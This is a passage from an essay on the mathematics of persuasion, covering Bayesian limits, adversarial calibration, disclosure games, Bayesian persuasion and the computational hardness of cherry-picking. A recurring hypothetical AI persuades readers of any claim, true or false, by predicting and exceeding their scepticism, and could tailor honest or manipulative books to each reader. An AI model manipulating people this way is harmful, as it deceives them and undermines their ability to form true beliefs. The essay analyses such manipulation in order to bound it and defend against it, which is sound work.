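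Suppose a listener whose probabilities aren't countably additive gives a claim 50% credence and is about to learn a positive whole number. If the claim is true, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the claim is false, each number has half that probability. These halved probabilities add up to only 1/2, and she spreads the other 1/2 over all the whole numbers without adding any probability to any single one. Every number is then twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so she knows in advance that her credence will rise to 2/3 whichever number she learns.

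So for this listener every argument can be more convincing than expected. Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, analyses an example with the same result, treating it as a paradox of finite additivity, and calls the conclusion only "seemingly paradoxical". Whatever the right response is, the exception doesn't help the library's AI. A person can read only a limited number of pages, and a finite alphabet allows only finitely many books of any given length, so the proofs need only finite sums.

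### The limits hold by the listener's own probabilities

The more serious limitation is that every probability in these proofs is the listener's own. The proofs limit how often she should expect to make a large shift, but those limits apply to how often she actually makes one only if her model of the arguer is right.

Suppose the AI can produce a compelling case for any claim, true or false. A listener at 1% knows that it always succeeds with true claims but has to guess how often it succeeds with false ones. Her guess determines both how far a compelling case moves her and how often she expects to see one:

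| Success rate she assumes for false claims | Her credence after a compelling case | How often she expects a compelling case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 9,801 | 99% | 1.01% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.99% |
| 10% | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 50.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 100% |

In every row the last two figures multiply to 1%, her prior, so she is coherent whichever guess she makes. But the AI in fact succeeds every time. A listener who guesses 1 in 9,801 is therefore certain to end at 99%, although she thought this had about a 1% chance of happening. Anyone who knows what the AI can do, including the AI itself, will predict this. Their forecast doesn't contradict hers, because conservation of expected evidence constrains only what she expects her own beliefs to become.

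Even honest evidence can have this effect on a listener whose model is wrong. Shafer and colleagues consider someone who is sure that a coin lands heads either 50% or 75% of the time. The true figure is about 63%, chosen so that both hypotheses fit equally well. In their simulation of 10,000 tosses, the likelihood ratio rises to 7.3 × 10^15 in favour of the 75% coin and later falls to around 10^-15. If she had started with even odds, at the peak she would have put the chance of her odds ever returning to even at less than 1 in 10^15. An arguer who shows her every toss and chooses only when to stop can leave her nearly certain of either hypothesis.

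Polson and colleagues simulated an error that favours one side. In their simulation, a coin lands heads 55% of the time, and a listener weighs whether it is fair or lands heads 80% of the time. Both hypotheses are false, but the fair coin is closer to the truth, and every fifteen tosses typically multiply the odds in its favour by about ten. In 500 runs of 300 tosses, the evidence against the fair coin never reached their threshold.

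Some mistakes matter less in practice. The statistician Peter Armitage pointed out that Bayesians can sample to a foregone conclusion too. Shafer and colleagues adapt his example to a listener who compares "biased to tails" with "biased to heads" and assigns zero probability to the coin being exactly fair. If the coin is exactly fair, her odds will eventually become as extreme as you like in both directions. But the swings grow so slowly that extreme odds may not appear within the lifetime of the universe.

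The evidence in the 63% case swings so wildly because the listener's model is wrong. Shafer and colleagues argue that an arguer can use those swings to lead her to whichever conclusion he wants only if she keeps the model despite them. They think the data can legitimately show that one of her hypotheses is false, but that this doesn't prove the other unless she knows that one of the two is correct. The reader of the library could reason the same way. If a book affects him in a way he thought nearly impossible, he should suspect that he was wrong about the AI before he concludes that he was wrong about Zoroastrianism.

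He can only do this by Bayes' rule if he already gave some probability to the possibility that the AI can make a compelling case for anything. Suppose he starts with a 1% credence in the claim and gives that possibility 5%. He then expects a compelling case at least 5% of the time, so seeing one can't raise his credence in the claim above 0.01/0.05, or 20%, whatever else he believes about the AI. If he had given that possibility no probability, and assumed a success rate of 1 in 9,801 for false claims, the same book would have raised his credence to 99%.

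## An arguer that predicts what the listener expects

A reader who had thought it more than 5% likely that the AI can argue for anything would have updated even less. But *On self-deception* argues that no precaution of this kind could work, because the AI would predict every adjustment and beat it.

Suppose an argument's strength is measured in points, and each point doubles the odds of a listener who takes the argument at face value. She chooses a discount, d, before she hears the argument, and only the strength above d moves her. An arguer who predicts d and delivers d + 1 will double her odds every time. If she finds out and raises her discount to d + 1, he delivers d + 2. To be safe, she would need a discount equal to itself plus one, which is impossible. In mathematical terms, her rule for raising the discount has no fixed point, which is a value that the rule leaves unchanged.

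Doubling the odds takes the reader of the library only from 1% to 2%. To bring him to 99%, the AI must multiply his odds by 9,801, so it must exceed his discount by a little over 13 points. But if the scale has no upper limit, the AI can make an argument of d + 14 points as easily as one of d + 1.

One commenter thought the AI's convincingness should not be infinite, because subtracting an infinite discount from an infinitely convincing argument gives an undefined result. It is safer to make it finite but larger than every other quantity in the problem. Suppose the strongest argument the arguer can make for any claim has strength M. He makes arguments of strength d + 1, where d is the listener's discount, for as long as he can, and arguments of strength M after that. Her discount rises to M and stays there because he can't make a stronger argument, and from then on his arguments don't move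 her at all. The story's author had expected the adjustments to settle on some positive credence and assumed that the AI could exploit it. With a limit on the argument's strength, however, that credence could be just 1%, and the AI may be unable to raise it.

The ceiling may be higher for true claims. Suppose it is 20 for false claims and 25 for true ones. A listener who discounts 12 points gets an argument of strength 13 whether or not the claim is true, so her odds double although she has learned nothing. If she discounts 20, the arguer delivers 21 for a true claim but only 20 for a false one, so an argument of strength 21 proves the claim. The author's point that truths are easier to argue for is correct in this model, but the difference appears only when the listener discounts enough to push the arguer near the top of the arguer's range.

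A listener won't know either ceiling exactly. Another commenter noted that uncertainty usually grows with the size of what you are measuring, so for an extremely well-written book, uncertainty about the writing far outweighs the evidence. Suppose the ceilings are one point apart, and the strength the listener observes is the relevant ceiling plus a normally distributed error. If the error has a standard deviation of half a point, an argument observed exactly at the ceiling for true claims is 7.4 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the argument is 1.005 times as probable.

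The regress assumes that the listener chooses her discount before she sees the argument. A listener who updates by Bayes' rule can let the discount depend on the argument she receives, which also avoids the regress, without a ceiling. If she knows that the arguer will deliver d + 1 whether the claim is true or false, the strength she sees is equally probable either way, so she should subtract all of it. Even an arguer who predicts this rule perfectly can't find an argument that beats it. The author's inference from "the AI can predict my discount" to "the AI can beat my discount" therefore fails unless the listener's rule leaves some strength undiscounted. However, a listener who subtracts everything learns nothing from this arguer, even when he is right.

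### Forecasts that an opponent can see

Statisticians have studied a similar contest between a forecaster and an opponent who sees each forecast before deciding the outcome. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent Bayesian expects to be calibrated. But this result, too, is only about what she expects, and an opponent can choose outcomes that make her miscalibrated.

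Suppose he makes it rain whenever her forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. It then rains every time she says 30% and never when she says 80%. Any forecast she gives will be off by at least 50 percentage points.

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) uses a gentler opponent, who controls only the chance of rain. For forecasts up to 50%, he makes the chance 50 percentage points higher than the forecast. For higher forecasts, he makes it 100% minus the forecast. A forecast of 30% then produces an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% produces a 30% chance. No forecast matches the chance it produces, so this rule has no fixed point either. The reason here is a jump in the rule, not an endless climb, which is impossible for probabilities. The chance of rain drops from 100% to just under 50% as the forecast passes 50%. A rule without jumps that turns probabilities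 into probabilities always has a fixed point.

*Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) shows that sequences of weather this awkward are typical in a topological sense, even though a coherent forecaster gives them a total probability of zero.

An arguer who picks his own topics can choose whether the next claim he argues for is true, whereas the AI can't control whether Zoroastrianism is true. He could choose a true claim whenever his case will leave the listener less than 50% confident in it, and a false one whenever it will leave her at least 50% confident. If a compelling case always leaves her 90% confident, everything he argues for would be false.

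*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that the forecaster can win if she randomises. The opponent may know the probability of each forecast, but he must choose the weather before he learns which one she drew. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simple method. For each forecast, she records a gap, the number of rainy days on which she used it minus the number it implied. Suppose she has forecast 40% on ten days and it rained on seven of them, so the gap is +3. She has forecast 50% on ten other days and it rained on four, so that gap is −1. She now draws 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, in inverse proportion to the sizes of the gaps.

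Rain would make the record of her 40% forecasts worse but improve the record of her 50% forecasts, and a dry day would do the opposite. To first order, the damage is the gap multiplied by the outcome minus the forecast, where rain counts as 1 and a dry day as 0. Her expected damage is

rain: 1/4 × 3 × 0.6 + 3/4 × (−1) × (−0.5 + 1) = 0.075

dry: 1/4 × 3 × (−0.4) + 3/4 × (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.075

so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over the other. If he had seen the draw first, he could have caused damage of 1.8 by making it rain on a forecast of 40%, or 0.5 by keeping it dry on a forecast of 50%.

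The remaining error depends on how finely she divides her forecasts. If they are one percentage point apart, a variant of the method brings her average calibration error down to half a point in the long run. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that she can't eliminate the error with a fixed spacing. An opponent who knows the odds of each draw can keep bringing it back to at least a quarter of the spacing, or 2.5 points if her forecasts are ten points apart.

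Foster and Hart say their calibration method doesn't predict anything. They describe it as "backcasting" because it only makes new errors tend to offset old ones. A listener who used it against the arguer who picks his topics would have credences that matched how often his claims were true, but she still wouldn't know which ones were true.

Randomising also fails if the opponent sees the draw. *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, gives a method that works even then, provided that the test of the forecasts is continuous. A gambler tests the forecaster by betting at the odds she gives. Before each forecast, he announces how much he would bet for or against rain at every probability she might choose, and this amount must vary continuously with the probability. If he would bet nothing at some probability, she chooses that one. If he would bet on rain at every probability, she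 says 100%, and a bet on rain at those odds can't make a profit. If he would bet against rain at every probability, she says 0%, and his bet again can't make a profit. There are no other cases, because a continuous amount can't change sign without passing through zero. His capital therefore never grows, whether or not it rains.

Against the opponent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50%, her forecasts approach 50%. They are still on the wrong side of 50% every day, but Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who measures forecasts with finite precision can detect this. Foster and Hart argue that this weaker kind of calibration is enough for people who respond to nearly equal forecasts in nearly the same way. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) derives the randomised result from the continuous one by smoothing out the jumps in the gambler's bets.

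So an arguer who adapts to his listener doesn't necessarily make every credence she could hold wrong. Suppose that 60% of the claims he argues for are true when her final credence will be near 0%, and that this share falls linearly to 10% as her final credence approaches 100%. If she ends at 40%, then 40% of his claims are true, so her credence is right even if she knows exactly how he responds to her.

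### Credences that make themselves wrong

Philosophers use the term "anti-expert" for someone whose opinions on a subject tend to be wrong. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, Egan and Elga (2005) distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth very well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to give wrong answers. They argue that you should respond very differently to learning that one of your faculties is unreliable than to learning that it is anti-reliable, and they prove limits on how mistaken you can reasonably think you are.

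A listener who knows her own credence in a claim can't coherently be 90% sure that the arguer has put her on the wrong side of it. She is on the wrong side if her credence is at least 50% and the claim is false, or if it is below 50% and the claim is true. If her credence is 80%, she must think there is a 20% chance that she is wrong. If it is 30%, the chance is 30%. No credence makes the chance more than 50%. She can, however, coherently be 90% sure that somebody else is on the wrong side. Christensen (2007) describes the extreme version, in which believing a claim would give you reason to think it false, and failing to believe it would give you reason to think it true.

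The library's AI converts its reader to whichever religion the dice pick, true or not, so his judgement of the book is unreliable. Unlike the listener here, he can correct for this by ignoring how convinced he feels and going back to 1%, because doing so doesn't make Zoroastrianism any more likely to be true. An arguer who picks his topics can adapt to the listener's correction. If she noticed that only a tenth of the claims she believed at 90% were true, she might lower her next credence to 10%, but the arguer would then argue for something true.

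But Bommarito (2010) argues in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* that the verdict against calling yourself an anti-expert is too strong for real people, and describes cases in which doing so makes them more rational. This seems right about someone who has noticed a bad habit of judgement but hasn't yet managed to correct it. Such a person's credences are already incoherent, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

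A sentence can cause the same problem without an opponent. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) discusses a sentence that says its own probability is not greater than 1/2. If your credence in it is 1/2 or less, the sentence is true and you should be certain of it. If your credence is higher, the sentence is false and you should give it no credence. This is the same rule the weather opponent follows, with almost the same jump at 50%.

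Michael Caie has argued that in some self-referential situations it is rational to have credences that break the probability axioms. Breaking them can lower your squared error. Suppose you give the sentence a credence of 1/2 and its negation 0. The sentence is then true, so your errors are 1/4 and 0, which total 1/4. If you obey the axioms, the two credences must add up to 1, and your total error is at least 1/2.

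But these incoherent credences would let someone guarantee that you lose money. You would consider it fair to sell a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true for 50 cents, and to give away one that pays $1 if it is false. You would collect 50 cents and pay out $1 either way. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. In the abstract of her 2015 reply to Caie, on PhilPeople, Campbell-Moore objects that his way of measuring accuracy conflicts with Dutch book considerations and depends on which scoring rule one uses. She also denies that the probability axioms are what prevents a person in such a case from having accurate beliefs about her own credences. In her thesis, she suggests that this may be a case in which you should not bet according to your credences at all.

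### The comparison with Newcomb's problem

A commenter in the library thread raised Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it forecast that the player would leave the open one. People who take only the closed box tend to get the $1 million. But the contents are fixed before the player chooses, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking the closed box alone.

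The library resembles Newcomb's problem in that the AI has acted on a forecast of the reader before he does anything. But a player in Newcomb's problem can make either choice and find that the predictor forecast it correctly, so both choices are stable. In the regress of discounts, no choice is stable, because the AI uses its forecast to make whichever discount the reader chooses too small. Death in Damascus, another puzzle in decision theory, is a closer match. A man knows that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting in the predicted city. Deciding on either city gives him a reason to prefer the other.

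Another difference is that the forecast in Newcomb's problem determines the money the player wants, while in the library it determines only the book and has no effect on whether Ahura Mazda exists, which is what the reader wants to know. The reader therefore has a stable answer that the man in Damascus lacks, which is to discount everything the book adds and keep his prior.

An AI could create a real Newcomb problem by writing an honest book for every reader it expects to trust it and a manipulative one for every reader it expects to be suspicious. Both kinds of reader would then be right about their books. A reader would benefit from being the trusting kind, but once he has the book, changing his attitude can't change its contents. Decision theorists disagree about Newcomb's problem because of this same conflict. The AI in the thread has no such policy, so the case only resembles a Newcomb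 problem.

### What the arguer would need

It seems that the AI can always exceed the reader's expectation only if it predicts that expectation perfectly, never runs out of stronger arguments, and faces a reader who can neither randomise nor abstain.

If the AI could always find a stronger argument, it would do almost as well with poor predictions of the reader's discount as with perfect ones. Suppose its estimate of the discount has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If it aims 4 points above its estimate, it will beat the discount 97.7% of the time, and it can raise that rate by adding a larger margin. When its arguments are already nearly as strong as they can be, it has no room for a margin, so errors in prediction start to matter.

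A human reader could finish only finitely many different books, and at least one of them would feel as convincing to him as any could. So there is a limit on how convincing a book can be to him, and the regress of discounts must stop somewhere. But he doesn't know where the limit is, and if he guesses too low, an AI that does know can exceed his guess. The AI would still have to find a book that convincing, which may take a lot of work.

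The reader can randomise, for example by rolling one die after the AI has finished the book and multiplying the result by ten to get his discount. If the scale goes above 60, the AI can write a book of strength 61 and beat every roll. Randomising worked against the weather opponent because rain that made one forecast worse made another better, but a stronger book never does worse against any discount. If the ceiling is 45, a roll of five or six defeats the AI, so its chance of success falls to two-thirds, whereas a fixed discount of 60 would defeat it every time.

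The reader could also choose his discount at random, with no upper limit. He might toss a coin until it lands tails and discount one point for each head. No book of finite strength could then be certain to beat his discount, so it would be false to say that a book "always" beats it. But a book of strength 20 would fail only about once in a million readings, which is too rare to help him much.

Abstaining is more promising when no precise credence is stable. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational person should suspend judgement about sentences such as "The probability of this sentence is not above 1/2." Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, gives some sentences of this kind only a range of probabilities. If a reader's expectation of the book were also a range, the AI would have no single figure to exceed. But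 he would still have to decide whether to pray to Ahura Mazda, and the AI can try to predict what would make him do it.

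## What a persuader can achieve when the listener knows the motive

Economists have studied arguers who are less powerful than the library's AI. In their models, the arguer wants the listener to do something, such as buy a product or convict a defendant. The listener knows what he wants and allows for it, and he knows that she will. To avoid an endless regress of adjustments, economists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only their own. Most of the models also limit the arguer to true evidence, so he can't win with rhetorical tricks.

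### Silence as the worst news

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. He may stay silent but may not lie. The higher the quality the buyer expects, the more she pays.

If every seller stayed silent, the buyer would expect a quality of 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to prove it. Once they do, silence means 1, 2 or 3. The buyer then expects a 2 from a silent seller, so a seller with a 3 proves it too. Silence now means 1 or 2, which averages 1.5, so a seller with a 2 also proves it. Only sellers with a 1 are left, and the buyer treats silence as proof of a 1. Economists call this process unravelling, and it reveals every product's quality even though disclosure is voluntary.

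Milgrom proved this in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) for a salesman with any number of pieces of data, who may conceal them or describe them vaguely but may not misreport them. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The proof relies on conservation of expected evidence. The salesman can always reveal all his data, so his report in equilibrium must leave the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality as full disclosure would. But her estimate, averaged over all the data he might have, must equal her prior estimate under either policy. Since her estimate after his report is never lower than under full disclosure and has the same average, the two must be equal, and he never gains from being vague.

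In another equilibrium, the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom rejects this equilibrium as unreasonable because a buyer who received precise information would want to act on it.

If the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's data, however, Milgrom shows that there is an equilibrium in which he presents the most favourable items and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of these. She isn't fooled, but she learns less than she would from the full set. The listener reasoned the same way in the earlier calculation, where the arguer showed his best four arguments. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) studies firms and campaigners who use personal data to decide what to show each listener. It finds that both sides can benefit, depending partly on whether listeners are wary of the practice.

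In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Milgrom and Roberts asked whether a listener needs to hear from competing arguers. A listener who is sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what the arguer wants may not need a second arguer, because she will assume that anything the first one withholds hurts his case, and this gives him a reason to disclose it. A listener who lacks this knowledge can't generally rely on competition to replace it. But competition can help even a naive listener if the arguers' interests are opposed enough, because each will then reveal what the other would like to hide. This fits Yudkowsky's point that opposing arguers help most when a question has only two sides.

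### When the arguer may have nothing to show

Milgrom assumed that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling stops early if a silent salesman might have no evidence.

Suppose only half of sellers have proof of their product's quality, and the others can't prove that they have none. Take ten sellers, one with proof and one without at each level of quality from 1 to 5. The five without proof must stay silent. If the sellers who can prove a 1 or a 2 join them, the seven silent products have a total quality of 18, an average of 2.57. This is an equilibrium, because a seller who can prove a 2 prefers to be taken for a 2.57 and a seller who can prove a 3 does not. Two sellers can now hide bad news. The five without proof lose out, because their products average 3 but the buyer values them at 2.57. *Disclosure models* (Jiang, 2025)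 describes this as giving silent managers the "benefit of doubt", though investors remain sceptical of them.

If 90% of sellers have proof, the buyer's estimate after silence falls to 1.71, and only sellers with the worst product hide their proof. So listeners give an arguer less benefit of the doubt when they think the arguer would have found good evidence if there were any. A very capable arguer who offers nothing is in nearly the same position as the silent seller in the first example.

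Hyun Song Shin studied arguers who may know some facts and not others. When the seller of the diamond box was sure to know about all ten signs and mentioned only the blue stamp, the buyer's credence fell from 50% to below 4%. Suppose instead that he has an independent 50% chance of checking each sign and mentions every sign he finds. A sign then goes unmentioned 70% of the time if the box holds a diamond and 80% of the time if it is empty. Each of the nine unmentioned signs multiplies her odds by 0.875 instead of 0.667, and her credence falls only to 31%.

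### The prosecutor's investigation

In these disclosure games, the arguer already has his evidence and decides what to show. He may have more influence if he can decide what to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two errors equally bad, so she convicts if her credence in guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts.) Both start with a 30% credence in guilt. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question. The judge sees what he chose, and the law requires him to report the full result.

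If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He can get more convictions with a test that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people get that result. The judge's credence in guilt is then exactly 50%, and she convicts all 60. The other 40 are certainly innocent, and she acquits them.

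Her average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her prior. The prosecutor gets twice as many convictions as a perfect test would produce, without deceiving her. She knows that he designed the test to get as many convictions as possible, and she still has no better option than to convict. She also gains nothing from the test. She is right about 70 defendants, the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, and she would have been right about 70 if she had acquitted everyone.

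The prosecutor can't get a conviction more than 60% of the time, because by the p/q limit, a judge who starts at 30% can expect to reach 50% or more at most 0.3/0.5 of the time. His test reaches this limit because it never raises her credence above the 50% he needs, and it lowers her credence to zero when it fails to get a conviction. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some test produces it, so conservation of expected evidence is the only constraint on what he can do to a coherent listener's beliefs.

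They also give a way to find the best test from a graph. They plot the arguer's payoff against the listener's credence, then draw the lowest curve that stays on or above the plot and never bends upwards. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below a credence of 50% and 1 from there up, so his curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a credence of zero to 1 at 50%, then stays flat. The curve's height at the prior is the best average payoff he can get, which is 0.6 for a prior of 30%.

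The shape of the graph therefore determines whether an arguer can gain. The prosecutor gains because the judge would acquit at 30% as well as at 0%, so bad news leaves the prosecutor no worse off. If an arguer only wants the listener's credence to be as high as possible, his graph is a straight line. His average payoff is then the listener's average credence, which no test can raise.

The library's reader must also decide whether to pray to Ahura Mazda. If he fears divine punishment enough, he might start to pray at a credence of 10%. An investigator who gave him only honest evidence could then persuade him to pray in up to one case in ten, even though his credence starts at 1% and stays there on average.

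To use this method, the arguer has to know the listener's threshold. Robertson points out that judges probably think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If the judge needs a credence of 90%, the prosecutor's best test gets convictions a third of the time, slightly more often than a perfect test would. But a prosecutor who wrongly thinks she needs only 50% will design a test that raises her credence to 50%, and she will never convict. Robertson finds that the prosecutor can benefit even when the judge strongly dislikes convicting innocent people, as long as he doesn't underestimate how strongly.

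### Why the prosecutor has to commit himself

The example depends on the prosecutor choosing the investigation openly and being unable to change or misreport the result. Without that commitment, he would say "guilty" whatever the test showed. The judge would know this, so his statement would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and she would stay at 30% and acquit everyone. In slides on a laboratory version of these games, Frechette (2017) sorts them by whether the listener can verify the arguer's messages and whether the arguer has committed to a policy. Economists call it "cheap talk" when the listener cannot verify the messages and the arguer has made no commitment.

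Verification can make up for some of the missing commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes are the same as before if the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ran and the prosecutor can withhold the result but not misstate it. This happens through unravelling, in which the judge takes the prosecutor's silence to mean that the result was bad for the prosecutor.

Some institutions provide this kind of commitment. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients, so readers can see what the researchers set out to measure.

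An arguer with less commitment can't do better than the prosecutor. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the prosecutor gains at least as much as he could in any other communication game with the same preferences and priors. This limit also applies to skilled arguers, but only if the listener understands how they produce their evidence. The library's reader lacks that understanding, which Kamenica (2019) makes part of the definition of Bayesian persuasion.

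### Arguers and listeners with different priors

The prosecutor and the judge both start at 30%, so they agree about how often each result will occur. When an arguer and a listener start from different credences, the arguer can expect to change the listener's average belief. Suppose the arguer is 90% sure of a claim, the listener is 10% sure, and a test will settle it. The arguer expects the listener's credence after the test to average 90%, while the listener expects it to average 10%. Both expectations are coherent, because the arguer's is about the listener's beliefs and not his own.

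It might seem that an arguer can gain from this only if the listener is more sceptical than he is. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, show that this is wrong. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. Its benefit to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the benefit he expects. They start with these credences:

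| Benefit | Politician | Bureaucrat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, but the politician expects only 1.1, so she thinks a pilot study that revealed the exact benefit would reduce his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can commission a study that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. His effort falls to 1.5 if it is, and rises to 1.83 if it isn't, because he then considers a benefit of 2 five times as likely as a benefit of 1. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the benefit isn't 1.5, so she expects his effort to average 0.9 × 1.83 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.8. He thinks the chance is only 60%, so he expects an average of 1.7, the same as before the study.

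The politician conceals nothing, and they agree on what the study would show for each possible benefit. But she chose a question whose likely answer will mislead him, so she expects a true result to move his estimate further from the 1.1 she considers correct. Alonso and Câmara prove that with three or more possibilities, such a question exists for almost every pair of priors if the listener's action depends only on the average he expects and the arguer's payoff changes smoothly with that action. With only two possibilities, a politician who simply wants more effort can't do this to someone who is already more optimistic than she is.

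Different priors change how likely the arguer thinks each outcome is, but they don't let him produce any new pattern of beliefs in the listener. Whether he actually gains depends on whose probabilities are closer to the truth.

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model an adviser who wants the same things as the decision maker but starts from a different prior. In their model, the more the two disagree, the harder the adviser works to find evidence, but the less of it he discloses.

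### The cost of finding a persuasive selection

All these models assume the arguer can find his best policy. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asks how much computation the arguer would need to find a persuasive selection of facts. The arguer has a list of true facts, each of which rules out some possibilities, and wants to know whether stating some of them would leave the listener with at least a certain credence in his claim. Wojtowicz says this problem is NP-complete. The arguer can quickly check whether a given selection works, but a method that always found one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has a fast method. Most computer scientists think no such method exists.

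Wojtowicz's published proof contains a mistake, which Grastien (2025) corrects in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*. In Wojtowicz's version of the problem, the arguer tries to make the listener certain. That case is easy because additional true facts can only rule out more possibilities, so if any selection of facts makes her certain, stating all of them will too. Grastien proves that the problem is hard when the arguer aims for a level of confidence below certainty.

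His proof uses exact cover, a problem already known to be NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether you can choose sets from a collection so that every object is in exactly one chosen set. For example, if the objects are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3}, then A and C are an exact cover, but A and B are not, because both contain object 2.

Grastien turns each set into a fact the arguer can state. For this example, his construction is equivalent to 105 equally likely possibilities, with the claim true in 40 and false in 65. Of the 65, ten are tied to each object, and the other 35 remain whatever the arguer states. Each fact helps the arguer by ruling out the ten possibilities tied to each object in its set. For each of those objects, it also rules out one possibility in which the claim is true, and no two facts rule out the same one. If two stated facts share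 an object, the arguer therefore loses two possibilities in which the claim is true but rules out the ten tied to that object only once.

| Facts stated | Possibilities left where the claim is true | Possibilities left where it is false | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 65 | 38.1% |
| A | 38 | 45 | 45.8% |
| A and B | 36 | 35 | 50.7% |
| A, B and C | 35 | 35 | 50.0% |
| A and C | 37 | 35 | 51.4% |

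If the target is 37/72, or 51.4%, only the exact cover reaches it. The same construction works for any collection of sets that together include every object, so a fast way to find persuasive selections would also be a fast way to find exact covers. This example has only eight selections to try, but 30 facts would give more than a billion.

Wojtowicz thinks this helps explain why persuasion has employed so many skilled people, and he asks what will happen when AI can do the searching. He also uses it to explain why people accept arguments built from public facts. They could have selected the facts themselves, but checking somebody else's selection is much easier. He extends the result to persuaders who offer an interpretation of known data.

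But the listener in this model updates on the facts and ignores how the arguer chose them. She can easily check that A and C together give 51.4%, but that doesn't show whether the arguer left out B because it would have hurt the case. If she also knows B, she can use all three facts and arrive at 50% without searching for anything.

The result also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that typical persuasion is hard. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy. If the buyer takes the signs at face value, the seller of the diamond box can easily choose what to say, because the signs are independent and he can mention every one that favours a diamond. Finding the best selection can be hard, but even in Grastien's construction a nearly perfect one is easy to find. An arguer who states every fact gets the listener to 50%, and with 30 objects the target is less than half a percentage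 point higher.

Other persuasion problems are hard too. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* (2015) considers a listener who chooses among several actions whose payoffs are independent but follow different distributions. Computing how well the arguer's best policy would do is then at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP-complete problem. A listener might try to protect herself by announcing in advance which evidence she will accept, but *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) proves that when the arguer's evidence is limited, it can be hard to find a rule even slightly better than half as good as the best one.

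## Persuading by supplying the interpretation

The seller and the prosecutor influence a listener by choosing which facts she learns. An arguer can also influence her by interpreting facts she already has. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) gives the example of an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to estimate the chance that his sixth will succeed, and she starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If his success rate was the same for all five startups, her estimate should be 4/7, or 57%. The entrepreneur tells her that he changed after the second failure, so only the last three count. If that is right, her estimate should be 4/5, or 80%.

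He has told her nothing new about the record, but his account explains it better. The probability of this exact record is 1 in 60 if his success rate stayed the same, and 1 in 12 if it changed after the second startup. An investor who prefers whichever account makes the facts more probable will believe him, even if he never changed.

### How far a better-fitting model can move a listener

In the theory, a model specifies how probable the data would be if a claim were true and how probable if it were false. The listener has her own model, and the arguer proposes another after seeing the data. The listener calculates each model's fit, which is the probability of the data under that model, averaged over her prior. She adopts the arguer's model if it fits at least as well as hers, then updates by Bayes' rule using the model she chose.

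This rule limits what the arguer can do. Let p be her prior in the claim and F the fit of her own model. If she adopts the arguer's model, then

posterior = p × P(data | claim, his model) / P(data | his model).

The probability on top can't be more than 1, and the one underneath can't be less than F, or she would have kept her own model. So

posterior ≤ p/F.

The persuader reaches this limit if his model makes the data certain when the claim is true. When the claim is false, his model must make the data just probable enough that it fits them as well overall as the listener's model does.

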